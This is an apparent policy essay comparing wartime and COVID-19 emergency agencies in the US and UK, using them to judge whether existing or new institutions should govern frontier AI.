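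In April 1952, with the steelworkers' union about to strike, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills, arguing that troops in Korea needed the steel. No statute gave the president that power, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar power in 1947. The companies sued at once. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*.

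Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the standard way to analyse such cases. Jackson thought presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. This helps explain why Yakus lost and the steel companies won. OPA was acting under a detailed statute, whereas Truman relied on the war and had no statute authorising the seizure. A president who wanted to halt an AI training run would be in a much stronger position with even a brief authorisation from Congress than with only a declaration of emergency.

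### Where the speed came from

The months in the table run from the declaration of war in April 1917 for the War Industries Board, from May 1940 for OSRD, from the bombing of Hiroshima for the Atomic Energy Commission, from the invasion of South Korea for the National Production Authority, and from Pearl Harbor for the rest. "Working order" is a judgement about when each body could do its main job.

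| Body | Months to working order | Legal basis | Main source of staff | Job | Main failure | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board | 11 | Old act, strengthened in 1918 | Business | Produce | Too weak in its first winter | 1918 |
| OSRD | 6 | Old act, then executive order | Universities and firms | Produce | Favoured strong institutions | 1947 |
| War Production Board | 19 | Executive orders and war statutes | Earlier agencies and business | Produce | Lost control of military orders | 1945 |
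| Office of Price Administration | 16 | New act | Lawyers, economists and volunteers | Restrain | Evasion and farm exemptions | 1947 |
| Manhattan Project | 9 | The Army's existing and wartime powers | Army, universities and firms | Produce | Almost no oversight | 1946 |
| Removal of Japanese Americans | Under 4 | Executive order, then new act | Army and a new agency | Restrain | Imprisoned innocent people | 1946 |
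| Atomic Energy Commission | 17 | New act | Manhattan Project | Both | Promoted what it regulated | 1975 |
| National Production Authority | 12 | New act based on old ones | Commerce Department and business | Produce | A year of stopgap priorities | 1953 |

The wartime effort moved quickly mostly because new bodies used existing ones. The Army and Navy could buy weapons but needed an outsider to settle their quarrel over steel. Nelson could do that, but he had no buyers or factories of his own. The Controlled Materials Plan worked because Eberstadt had the new Board set the totals and left the details to the services. OSRD and the Manhattan Project divided work in a similar way with universities and companies.

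*Assaying the Record* goes further, arguing that Germany and Japan suffered because they left mobilisation to existing ministries, which could not adapt. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because better-run ministries could not have given Germany the oil that America had. The historian Adam Tooze argued in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that Germany had mobilised hard from the start of the war and was mainly short of resources.

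Creating an agency took days or weeks, but getting it to work usually took about a year or more. A government facing a dangerous AI model next month could therefore announce a new agency but not depend on it, which supports using existing powers as a stopgap. The same record suggests that three years may be too pessimistic a guess for how long a good replacement would take. If *T* in the earlier model of delay is 18 months instead of three years, waiting leaves a risk of 3.3*h* and using the old institutions in the meantime leaves 3.0*h*. The stopgap still helps, but half as much, so a smaller delay to the replacement would be enough to cancel the gain.

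The wartime agencies had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Pearl Harbor had united Congress, money was almost unlimited, and most companies wanted the work. Only OPA tried to restrain legitimate businesses across the economy, and it needed a new statute, criminal penalties and thousands of volunteers. A frontier AI regulator would watch about five companies instead of millions of shops, so evasion should be easier to detect. But the farm lobby rewrote the price control bill within weeks of Pearl Harbor, and a few rich companies could rewrite an AI bill just as effectively.

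Roosevelt could start quickly in 1940 because he could use an act Congress had passed 24 years earlier and an office that had existed only on paper. Congress could prepare similarly for an AI emergency by authorising a small body in advance and limiting its emergency orders as the July FRONTIER Act would have done.

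## The response to COVID-19

The United States entered the COVID-19 pandemic with standby laws like those Roosevelt had used in 1940. Since 2004 the FDA had been able to authorise unapproved tests, drugs and vaccines in an emergency, and a 2005 act shielded their makers from most lawsuits. British medicines regulations contained a similar emergency power. When the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, both governments had some of the law they needed, but they had no vaccine, too few tests and nobody in charge of getting more.

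The six questions about the wartime agencies apply here too. The evidence is better in one respect, because auditors, members of Parliament and a public inquiry have examined the British response independently and often harshly.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes it as a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Defense Department to speed up the development of a vaccine. Moncef Slaoui, a former research chief at the drug company GSK, led the science, and an Army general who specialised in supply ran operations.

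A vaccine developer normally finishes one stage of testing before paying for the next, and builds up production only when approval looks likely. The companies in Operation Warp Speed overlapped the stages and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The government carried much of the financial risk. It kept the large final trials, including Moderna's, which had 30,000 volunteers.

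Warp Speed backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies. If each had a one in three chance of working and their outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one working would have been 1 − (2/3)⁶, or 91%. If all six had relied on one technology that either worked or didn't, it would have been 33%. The FDA had authorised three of the six by the end of February 2021.

Most of the legal powers used in the US response to COVID-19 already existed. The Defense Department negotiated contracts outside the normal federal purchasing rules, under an authority it already used for weapons research. The Defense Production Act let officials give vaccine makers priority for supplies, and by December 2020 they had done so for 18 supply contracts, FDAnews reported. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had run the Manhattan Project, supervised construction at vaccine plants. Giving some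 customers priority delayed orders for others. That December, patients with a thyroid disease that threatens eyesight lost access to their drug because the factory that made it had to produce vaccines.

Congress's first large aid package supplied about $10 billion for the vaccine programme, and by October the programme's budget had reached about $18 billion. That was a large sum for a vaccine programme, but the American economy produced as much in under eight hours.

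The FDA authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December, just under seven months after Warp Speed's launch. Warp Speed was only partly responsible. Researchers had worked on the underlying technology for decades, and Moderna had injected its first volunteer in March, two months before the launch. Pfizer had refused federal research money but accepted a $1.95 billion order, payable only if the vaccine succeeded. Warp Speed's clearest contribution was to have doses ready when the trials ended.

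Administering the vaccines went worse. Officials had planned to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December 2020 but reached only about three million. State and local health departments had to give the shots, and they had received little money or advance notice to prepare. President Biden's administration dropped the name Operation Warp Speed in January 2021, and the partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense ended in December 2021.

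### The UK Vaccine Taskforce

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce began in April 2020 as a temporary unit inside the business department. Its chair, Kate Bingham, was a venture capitalist who had spent her career investing in new drugs, and she reported directly to the prime minister. Her staff came from industry, the civil service and the armed forces. By the end of the year they had reserved doses of seven vaccines. On 2 December the medicines regulator used its existing emergency power to authorise the Pfizer vaccine, before any other Western regulator did. Auditors put the expected cost of buying, making and delivering vaccines at up to £11.7 billion.

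The National Health Service (NHS), founded in 1948, then delivered the vaccines. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, reports in *Module 4 Chair's Statement* that almost 87% of adults in England had received at least one dose by July 2021. She cites an estimate that the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. Hallett credits the taskforce, but also earlier research, Britain's existing research networks and the regulator. Starmer (2026), responding as prime minister, added that a universal health system had made it possible to reach the whole population.

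A second taskforce, for drugs to treat COVID-19, had a similar temporary form and did less well. In a closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), a lawyer argued that it was slower, more bureaucratic and more limited in its results than the Vaccine Taskforce, and that this left people with weak immune systems behind. The lawyer was arguing a case, but the contrast matters for anyone who wants to copy the Vaccine Taskforce. Priority, money and a leader who knew the field set that taskforce apart, and a government can create a taskforce without any of them.

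The Vaccine Taskforce also left little manufacturing capacity behind. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) cite evidence from Clive Dix, a later chair, about Britain's lack of vaccine factories and the failure of a planned national manufacturing centre. The government merged the taskforce's work into its health security agency in 2022.

### How RECOVERY enrolled patients so fast

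The RECOVERY trial tested treatments on people in hospital with COVID-19. Two Oxford professors, Peter Horby and Martin Landray, drafted the plan in early March 2020 and enrolled the first patient nine days later, on 19 March. By 8 June the trial had enrolled more than 11,300 patients at 176 NHS organisations, an average of about 140 a day.

It was fast because it asked very little of overworked staff:

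1. Almost any hospital patient with COVID-19 could join, unless a doctor thought one of the treatments unsuitable.
2. A doctor or nurse who was already on the ward explained the trial, obtained consent and filled in a short online form.
3. A computer immediately assigned the patient at random to usual care or to usual care plus a treatment.
4. Staff completed one more form when the patient left hospital or died, or after 28 days. National health and death records supplied the rest.

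A national research body already paid for research nurses in most NHS hospitals. Regulators and an ethics committee approved the plan within days. The chief medical officers of the four UK nations wrote to every hospital urging doctors to enrol patients and not to give unproven drugs outside a trial.

The trial's size mattered because the researchers were looking for modest effects. They calculated that they would need about 2,000 patients on a drug and 4,000 on usual care to be reasonably sure of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 16%, and no single hospital could have enrolled that many.

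Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that suppresses the immune system. Doctors disagreed about whether it would help, and the World Health Organization advised against routine use. The trial gave it to 2,104 patients and compared them with 4,321 who received usual care. The final paper, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports how many died within 28 days.

| Patient's condition on joining | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care |
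|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen but not a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

The drug prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators. It may have harmed patients who needed no oxygen, though the apparent harm could be due to chance. The team announced the result on 16 June, and the NHS made the drug standard treatment the same day. By March 2021 it had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide, according to Hallett.

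RECOVERY was equally useful for ruling treatments out. In March, on weak evidence, the FDA had authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted. RECOVERY found in June that the drug did not save lives, and the FDA withdrew the authorisation within two weeks.

The trial was new, but its patients, nurses, records and legal approvals all came from existing institutions. It is the best case in either period for working through such institutions. But it depended on a single health service with linked records, which many countries lacked.

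### America's lost month of testing

Existing institutions did badly at testing in the United States. The CDC began developing a test kit in mid-January 2020, according to the summary of an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General. On 4 February the FDA authorised the kit for public health laboratories, which found within days that part of it didn't work.

The CDC's first COVID-19 test kits failed because one component was contaminated and another was badly designed, so that it could give a positive signal when no virus was present. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) attributes the failure to the agency's procedures rather than the science. The kits came from a small laboratory that BuzzFeed News described as underfunded and overburdened. NPR reported that the CDC sent them out even though a final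 quality check had suggested a third of them might fail.

A faulty kit would have mattered less if other laboratories had been free to use their own tests. Hospital laboratories normally could, because the FDA chose not to enforce its rules on tests that a laboratory made for its own patients. But the emergency declaration meant that, from 4 February, a laboratory needed the FDA's authorisation before using its own test for the new virus. One virologist at the University of Washington emailed his application and learned that he also had to post a paper copy with the files on a disc.

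The emergency power meant to speed up new products had therefore delayed COVID-19 tests. Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies came at a 'cost'* reports that for weeks no authorised alternative to the CDC's kit was available. On 26 February the agencies let laboratories leave out the kit's faulty component, and on 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before it had reviewed their work. By then the virus had been spreading in Seattle for weeks.

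The FDA's strict approval process was meant to ensure accurate tests, and a single national kit made results comparable. Each rule made sense separately, but together they let one laboratory's mistake stop most testing in the country. This is an example of the theorem of the second best, since strict approval did little harm until the only approved kit failed.

The FDA then overcorrected. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for past infection, without authorisation. Many of the tests were inaccurate, and the FDA reversed the policy in May.

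South Korea shows how reform before a crisis can help. After handling an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, badly in 2015, it created a fast route for authorising tests in an emergency. In late January 2020 officials met test makers and promised quick approval. They authorised the first commercial test on 4 February, the day the FDA authorised the CDC's kit, and the country had tested tens of thousands of people by the end of the month. In terms of the choice facing AI governance, South Korea had already reformed its institution, while the United States was relying on an existing one with a defect nobody had found.

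### NHS Test and Trace

A contact-tracing service finds infected people, asks who they have met and tells those contacts to stay at home. Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but too little coordinated laboratory capacity, so it stopped most community testing in March, according to *UK Covid Inquiry*, Hits Radio's summary of the public inquiry's latest findings.

On 7 May the government put Dido Harding, a former telecoms executive who chaired an NHS oversight body, in charge of NHS Test and Trace, a new service for England that opened three weeks later. Although it carried the NHS name, private companies ran most of its call centres. Councils and Public Health England, a government agency, already had teams that traced outbreaks of diseases such as measles, but these teams were small, and ministers chose to build a national operation instead of expanding them first.

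Test and Trace had a two-year budget of £37 billion, which people often mistake for the amount it spent. In its first year it spent £13.5 billion of the £22.2 billion available and signed 964 contracts worth £14.1 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021). In mid-June 2020 its call handlers were working for about 1% of the hours they were paid for, because so few cases reached them. In early February 2021 it still employed around 2,500 consultants at an average of £1,000 a day each, according to Wise's *Covid-19* in the medical journal *BMJ*. That comes to about £2.5 million a day, more than the RECOVERY trial's initial grant of £2.1 million, though the grant did not cover the NHS staff who enrolled the patients.

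Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, a cross-party group that examines government spending, severely criticised the service in two reports. In March 2021 it found no clear evidence that the service had reduced infections. It also criticised the service for having too few public health experts in senior roles and for having "ignored" councils, according to HuffPost UK's *‘No Clear Evidence’ Test And Trace Has Cut Covid Rates*. In October it concluded that the service had failed in its main objective of helping to break chains of transmission and let people return towards normal life. The committee's statement, published on Wired-Gov, notes that there had been two more national lockdowns since the service began.

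The committee's test was too simple, because a service can reduce infections and still fail to prevent a lockdown. The Institute for Government's *Gaps in policy, not just operational failings, are the problem* disputes the claim that there was no clear evidence of an effect, but agrees that leaving out local structures at the start was wrong and caused delay.

An accident later provided better evidence about contact tracing. In late September 2020, staff at Public Health England transferred case records using an old spreadsheet format that could hold only about 65,000 rows, and nearly 16,000 cases were left out. These people received their test results, but nobody traced their contacts for up to a week. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber compared areas that had lost many cases with similar areas that had lost few. They estimated that the error led to more than 125,000 extra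 infections and 1,500 deaths. Contact tracing evidently did some good, even while the service was struggling.

The weakest point of the test-and-trace system was isolation. If half of infected people get a test, tracers reach 80% of those people and 70% of their contacts, and 40% of those contacts stay at home, then 11% of the contacts who should isolate do so (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4). Paying contacts enough to raise compliance to 80% would double that share, while hiring more call handlers would hardly change it. These figures are illustrative, but the inquiry found that people lacked the financial and practical support they needed to isolate.

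Relying on local bodies would not have been enough either. Wales ran contact tracing through its councils and health boards, and it too went into lockdown twice that autumn and winter. Local directors of public health make a more limited claim in *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7* (De Souza, 2026), where they say they want a single UK-wide system that gives local teams defined roles from the outset and data down to postcode level.

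### A fast lane for ministers' contacts

Test and Trace was mostly weak, while Britain's purchase of masks and gowns raised the other worry, misdirection. Procurement law already let officials buy without competition in an emergency, and thousands of companies offered supplies in spring 2020. Officials created a "high-priority lane" for offers that ministers, MPs and senior officials passed on. In that lane, 47 of 493 suppliers (9.5%) won contracts, compared with 104 of 14,892 (0.7%) in the ordinary lane.

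Nobody had designed the lane to find the best suppliers, though some of the favoured ones may have been better. Officials often did not record who had referred a company. The Irish Times' *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic* (2026) reports the inquiry's estimate of the total waste, only part of which came through the fast lane. The inquiry called the lane "misguided" and wants a pool of officials trained in emergency buying, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026).

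The buyers had decades of procurement rules to follow, but an emergency exception let them set most of them aside. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic followed the same pattern. An old institution protects less against favouritism when its emergency powers suspend the procedures that made it trustworthy.

### Replacing Public Health England

On 18 August 2020, between the first and second waves, the health secretary announced that he would abolish Public Health England. He wanted one body that combined its scientists with the scale of Test and Trace. Public Health England was a small agency never meant to run mass testing, and critics suspected ministers wanted somebody to blame. Ministers could abolish the agency without a new statute because it was part of their own department.

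Public Health England's replacement, which Harding first led as the National Institute for Health Protection, was renamed the UK Health Security Agency before it opened. According to its statement to the inquiry (UKHSA, 2025), it was fully operational on 1 October 2021, more than 13 months after the announcement. In between, England went through its deadliest winter of the pandemic while staff did not know what their jobs would be. The new agency's controls and records were so poor that the government's auditor refused to give an opinion on its first accounts.

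Nobody has measured whether the reorganisation caused deaths. The vaccination campaign succeeded during the same months, but it was run by the NHS, which ministers had not reorganised. At a minimum, merging payrolls and rewriting job descriptions took up some of the government's limited attention during an emergency.

### War and pandemic compared

The months in the table are counted from 30 January 2020. "Working order" is again a judgement. It means that the two vaccine programmes had placed most of their main contracts, RECOVERY had enrolled its first patients, American laboratories could test widely, Test and Trace was reaching most contacts, and UKHSA was fully operational. For each case, the last column gives the most similar wartime body and the time that body took to reach working order.

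| Pandemic body | Months | Legal basis | Main source of staff | Job | Main failure | Ended | Wartime counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Warp Speed | 6 | Existing contracting and emergency laws | Two departments and industry | Produce | Slow first vaccinations | 2021 | Manhattan Project (9) |
| UK Vaccine Taskforce | 6 | Ministers' existing powers | Industry, finance and civil service | Produce | Left few factories | 2022 | OSRD (6) |
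| RECOVERY | Under 2 | Existing rules for trials | NHS and Oxford University | Produce | Covered only hospital patients | Continued with flu | OSRD (6) |
| CDC and FDA testing | 2 | 2004 emergency law | The agencies themselves | Both | Lost a month | Agencies continue | War Industries Board (11) |
| NHS Test and Trace | 12 | Ministers' existing powers, then new regulations | Contractors and consultants | Both | Neglected local teams and isolation | 2021 | Office of Price Administration (16) |
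| UKHSA | 20 | Ministers' control of their own agencies | The bodies it replaced | Both | Poor financial controls | Continues | War Production Board (19) |

In both periods, the best performers had a small new body that held the money and made the decisions, while organisations that already knew the work carried it out. Test and Trace instead had to build its own delivery network. The Office of Price Administration also needed to reach every town, but its local boards already knew the shops.

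The War Production Board and the UK Health Security Agency both replaced other bodies during emergencies. At the War Production Board, Donald Nelson kept the existing staff and systems working, whereas Britain announced that it would abolish the old body before designing its replacement.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People who want faster government often ask for another Manhattan Project or Warp Speed but seldom mention the therapeutics taskforce. Suppose governments create ten emergency bodies and three succeed. If people remember all the successes but only one of the seven failures, the remembered success rate is three in four, when the true rate is three in ten. Historians and auditors also prefer large and dramatic cases, so the wartime and pandemic bodies are not a fair sample for estimating how often emergency bodies succeed.

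A deeper difficulty is that most of the successes were in producing something, as in wartime. Warp Speed paid companies to do what they already wanted and took over much of their risk. Money would buy less influence over AI developers, since Warp Speed's budget equals a little over two months of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at the July 2026 rate.

The danger of COVID-19 was also much less disputed than the danger of AI. By April 2020 thousands of people were dying every day, and no industry profited from letting the virus spread. Governments could see from daily figures within weeks whether a measure was working. The worst harms feared from AI have not happened, and experts disagree enormously about how likely they are.

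### Price control and lockdowns were restraint too

A defender of the analogy can reply that governments restrained people in both emergencies, through price controls in one and lockdowns in the other. In March 2020 the British government closed most shops and restaurants and told almost everyone to stay at home. It did this under a 1984 public health act, and the regulations took effect three days after the prime minister's announcement. Many people thought the danger was exaggerated or that the lockdown would do more harm than the virus. An old law can evidently support severe restrictions at very short notice.

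The reply is right about what governments can do, but the pandemic offered favourable conditions for enforcing rules. A passer-by can see whether a pub is open but cannot see a training run inside a data centre. The British government also paid up to 80% of the wages of employees who could not work, at a total cost of about £70 billion. People complied less where it paid badly, as with self-isolation.

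Lockdown also shows that governments can be slow to use the powers they already have. Starmer (2025) told Parliament that the inquiry had judged the British response repeatedly "too little, too late". The inquiry cited modelling that suggested locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. Ministers had scientific advisers and the legal power to act, and they still waited as deaths rose. The warning signs from AI will probably be harder to read, so even where a legal power exists, there is no guarantee that anyone will use it in time.

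The closest pandemic parallel to regulating AI developers is the FDA's standard for authorising COVID-19 vaccines. In autumn 2020 the White House wanted a vaccine before the November election. The FDA's career scientists wanted companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the last dose, which made authorisation before the election almost impossible. The White House held up the guidance, but the FDA published the standard in October anyway. A long-established agency thus restrained wealthy companies against the president's wishes, over a risk that might not have existed.

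The US Food and Drug Administration could resist pressure to authorise a COVID-19 vaccine early partly because the vaccine companies were on its side. Nine of them had publicly promised in September 2020 not to seek authorisation early, since a vaccine that people distrusted would be worth little. AI developers don't need a regulator's approval to win customers. But if large buyers such as banks and hospitals insisted on independent tests, developers would have more reason to want a strict tester.

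### The lessons that survive

Some lessons do not depend on ample money or an agreed enemy, because they concern how a government organises the work.

The survey of twenty jurisdictions found that reporting duties written for other purposes now miss many AI failures. Regulators of banks, hospitals and power grids could follow the example of RECOVERY's short forms and add one or two questions about AI to the incident forms they already collect. The answers would quickly show where deployed models are failing, though not what happens inside a developer.

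The CDC's faulty test kit is a reason not to depend on one tester. If a single government unit had to approve every frontier model, one bad test or one dismissed director could block safe models or let through a dangerous one. But accepting results from anyone is also risky, as the FDA's experience with antibody tests showed. Using several evaluators and requiring them all to meet a published standard would avoid both mistakes.

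Test and Trace wasted much of its testing because too few people isolated. American AI policy has a similar problem. CAISI can find a danger, but nobody has a duty to act on what it finds. More money for AI testing would do little until someone has that duty.

The fate of Public Health England is relevant to the proposal to move CAISSI to another department. The move may be sensible, but Congress should order it before an emergency, let the unit keep testing throughout, and transfer its staff before closing anything.

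A remedy for favouritism has to work quickly. In the spring of 2020, a British official would have needed less than a minute per mask supplier to write down who had recommended it. The Commerce Department could likewise record the name of any executive or adviser who asks it to restrict or spare an AI model, and give that record to Congress within days.

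## Whether acting now blocks later reform

Using flawed institutions as a stopgap makes sense only if it does not prevent better ones from replacing them. In the model of delay, a stopgap loses all its advantage if it delays its replacement by 18 months when the risk is steady, or by eight months when the risk is rising. Some emergency measures have delayed reform much longer.

When Congress brought wages under wartime control in October 1942, it exempted reasonable insurance and pension benefits. Employers who could no longer attract workers with higher pay offered health insurance instead. Hospital insurance covered about one American in ten in 1940 and about half by 1950. Wage control ended in 1946, but by then employers, unions and insurers had a stake in insurance through work. Workers with this insurance had less reason to support President Truman's plan for national health insurance,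 which failed. Union bargaining and tax breaks also helped spread employer insurance, so the exemption was only part of the cause. More than 150 million Americans still get health insurance through an employer.

### How stopgaps block reform

The same could happen with AI. As long as the Commerce Department can halt a dangerous model with a letter, a senator who dislikes licensing can say that the government already has what it needs. A developer on good terms with the White House may also prefer private talks to published rules that treat its rivals equally, and the officials who conduct those talks have influence that a statute would limit. Both therefore have a reason to defend the unpublished framework of August 2026.

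Emergency powers can also outlive the emergency. This is the central argument of *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. He argues that the public demands action in a crisis, the government takes new powers, and it keeps some of them after the crisis passes, so its reach ratchets up. Higgs cared more about the scope of the government's authority than about its spending, and he stressed that each crisis changes what people expect a government to do.

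One of his examples bears directly on AI. In March 1933, more than 14 years after the armistice, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. In 1977 Congress moved the peacetime part of that power into the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which a president might now use against AI developers.

Critics doubt that crises explain as much as Higgs thought. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world, and that many Western governments were already growing before 1914. The thesis is also hard to test, because nobody can observe how large a government would have become without its wars.

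Most of the American wartime agencies closed within two years of the end of the fighting, while several of the wartime powers stayed in law. Somebody has to defend an agency's budget every year, but an unused power costs nothing, so nobody has much reason to repeal it. The lasting danger of the June 2026 directive is therefore more that a later president will inherit its broad reading of "export" than that a licensing office will grow up around it. People who think the government has too little power over AI may welcome that reading, but they will not get to choose which president uses it.

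### How stopgaps lead to reform

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid. More than 100 people died, many of them children. American law did not then require anyone to test a medicine for safety before selling it. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the medicine contained alcohol, and it contained none. Inspectors recovered most of the remaining stock on that ground.

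The old law had worked by luck, and everyone could see that the FDA lacked the power to demand evidence of safety from companies before they sold a new drug. Congress added this requirement in June 1938. It could act within months because reformers had been promoting a bill since 1933.

Insurance through work suited the people with the influence to change it, whereas the drug law failed publicly. These are only two cases, but a stopgap that works tolerably well for powerful people may be a greater obstacle to reform than one that fails badly.

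The June directive to Anthropic stretched an old law in much the same way, and Congress now has bills ready. But the government has kept its reasons secret, so legislators still do not know what danger a new law should empower officials to stop.

Officials also learn from stopgaps what a law should contain. The Commerce Department added exemptions to its June order within two weeks, and a good statute would include such exemptions from the start. The incident reports that California has required since January 2026 give legislators evidence that no federal official had before.

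### Four kinds of gradual change

Reform rarely comes in one step. The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen described four kinds of gradual change in "A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change" (2010). Which kind is likely depends on whether defenders of the current rules can veto a change and how much discretion officials have in applying those rules.

| Kind of change | What happens | AI example | Defenders' veto | Officials' discretion |
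|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | People add new rules or bodies to the old ones | A testing unit inside the Commerce Department | Strong | Low |
| Drift | The rules stay the same, but their effect changes because the world does | A threshold of computing power that misses newer, more efficient models | Strong | High |
| Conversion | Officials turn old rules to a new purpose | Export controls on the use of a model | Weak | High |
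| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | A federal licence instead of export letters | Weak | Low |

The theory fits American AI policy fairly well. Companies, senators and the president can all block a statute, so Congress tends to add to what exists. All three main federal bills would place a regulator inside an existing department. The executive has instead converted export laws to new uses, because those laws leave much to officials' judgement and hardly anyone can block an export letter.

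Replacing old rules with new ones (displacement) becomes possible when vetoes weaken, as they did after the deaths of 1937. A stopgap therefore harms reform when it gives someone with a veto more to lose from it. Refusing to act does not keep the options open either, because if officials leave every rule alone while AI changes, the rules will drift, covering less of it each year.

New statutes can also hinder reform. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that since the printing press, new technologies have provoked fear and then laws that protect established companies and replace durable legal principles with brittle rules. If that is right, a hasty AI statute could do more lasting damage than a hasty order, which officials can withdraw within weeks.

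### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock try to avoid both kinds of damage by building the government's capacity first and postponing most of the rules. Their strategy of radical optionality rests on four assumptions:

1. AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to limit its risks and gain its benefits.
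3. A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments have to start before the danger is plain.

Besides reporting rules and more testing, the proposals include better protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing catastrophic risks. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who tells the right agency about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. The proposals also include recruiting a "reserve corps" of private experts for emergencies and making good security for model weights a condition of federal contracts.

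One argument against early preemption is that Congress finds it hard to change course. It passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If Congress banned state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place, the ban would probably last, because Congress would be unlikely either to repeal it or to pass those rules later.

Their list leaves out an obvious measure, widening emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, because the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed how an administration could use such powers to punish a company. They would instead allow governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

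The plan may suit industry too well. It would cost developers almost nothing, and the companies that commented on Biden's proposed reporting rule accepted the rule's basic idea. A measure that no company opposes may change little. Winter and Bullock reply that stricter policies, such as a ban on frontier development, have no realistic chance, so people who favour them should support capacity-building as well. Their argument was more persuasive in April 2026 than it is now, because Congress is considering bills that would let officials block a release.

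An option to act is also worth nothing if nobody uses it. Britain had expert advisers and legal powers in March 2020 but still locked down too late. Suppose a well-prepared government could remove 60% of the risk if it recognised the danger in time, but had only a 40% chance of doing so. It would remove 24% of the risk on average, so a cruder rule that applied automatically and removed 30% would be better.

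No one can guarantee that the power to test AI models won't be abused, as Bullock (2026) admits in a shorter version of the argument. He and Winter answer that this power is much harder to misuse than an emergency power, and that Congress and the White House can supervise the testers. The first point is right, though it doesn't rule out abuse. White House supervision is less reassuring, because retaliation is most likely to begin there. The White House removed the head of the Commerce Department's testing unit even though the unit had no power over anyone.

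### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is the closest thing to radical optionality in practice. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, out of a taskforce set up earlier that year. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) records that a Labour government renamed it in February 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on national security and crime. Like its American counterpart, it is a new unit inside an older department, although its first host, the science department, had existed for only nine months when the institute was founded.

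Its strength is its staff, which includes more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits them with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and notes that testers in other countries, including the United States, use the institute's free software. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about ten times the American unit's budget for the year.

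The institute can ask a developer for a model, test it, and report its findings to the company, ministers and the public, but it cannot demand access, require incident reports or stop a release. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, and Narayan told Parliament that it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

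| | AI Security Institute (UK) | Federal testing unit (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Cabinet Office | Commerce Department |
| Annual budget | Almost six times the American unit's | About $15 million |
| Can demand a model | No | No |
| Can stop a release | No | No, but its department has used export controls |
| Influence on leaders | The prime minister cites its advice | Its tests seem to have had little effect in June |
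| Public research | Continues | Had stopped by November |

The two units have equally little legal power, so the differences between them come from money and political support. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee. In the letter, the institute warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and said it had found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on an AI accord in 2027. Winter and Bullock accept that governments may need real rules once transformative AI is imminent, and the institute's letter suggests that this point could be close.

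The institute may have delayed a British AI law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and Britain still has none. Ministers could point to a world-leading institute and say that the problem was being handled well. But few countries without a frontier developer have such a law, so Britain might not have had one even without the institute.

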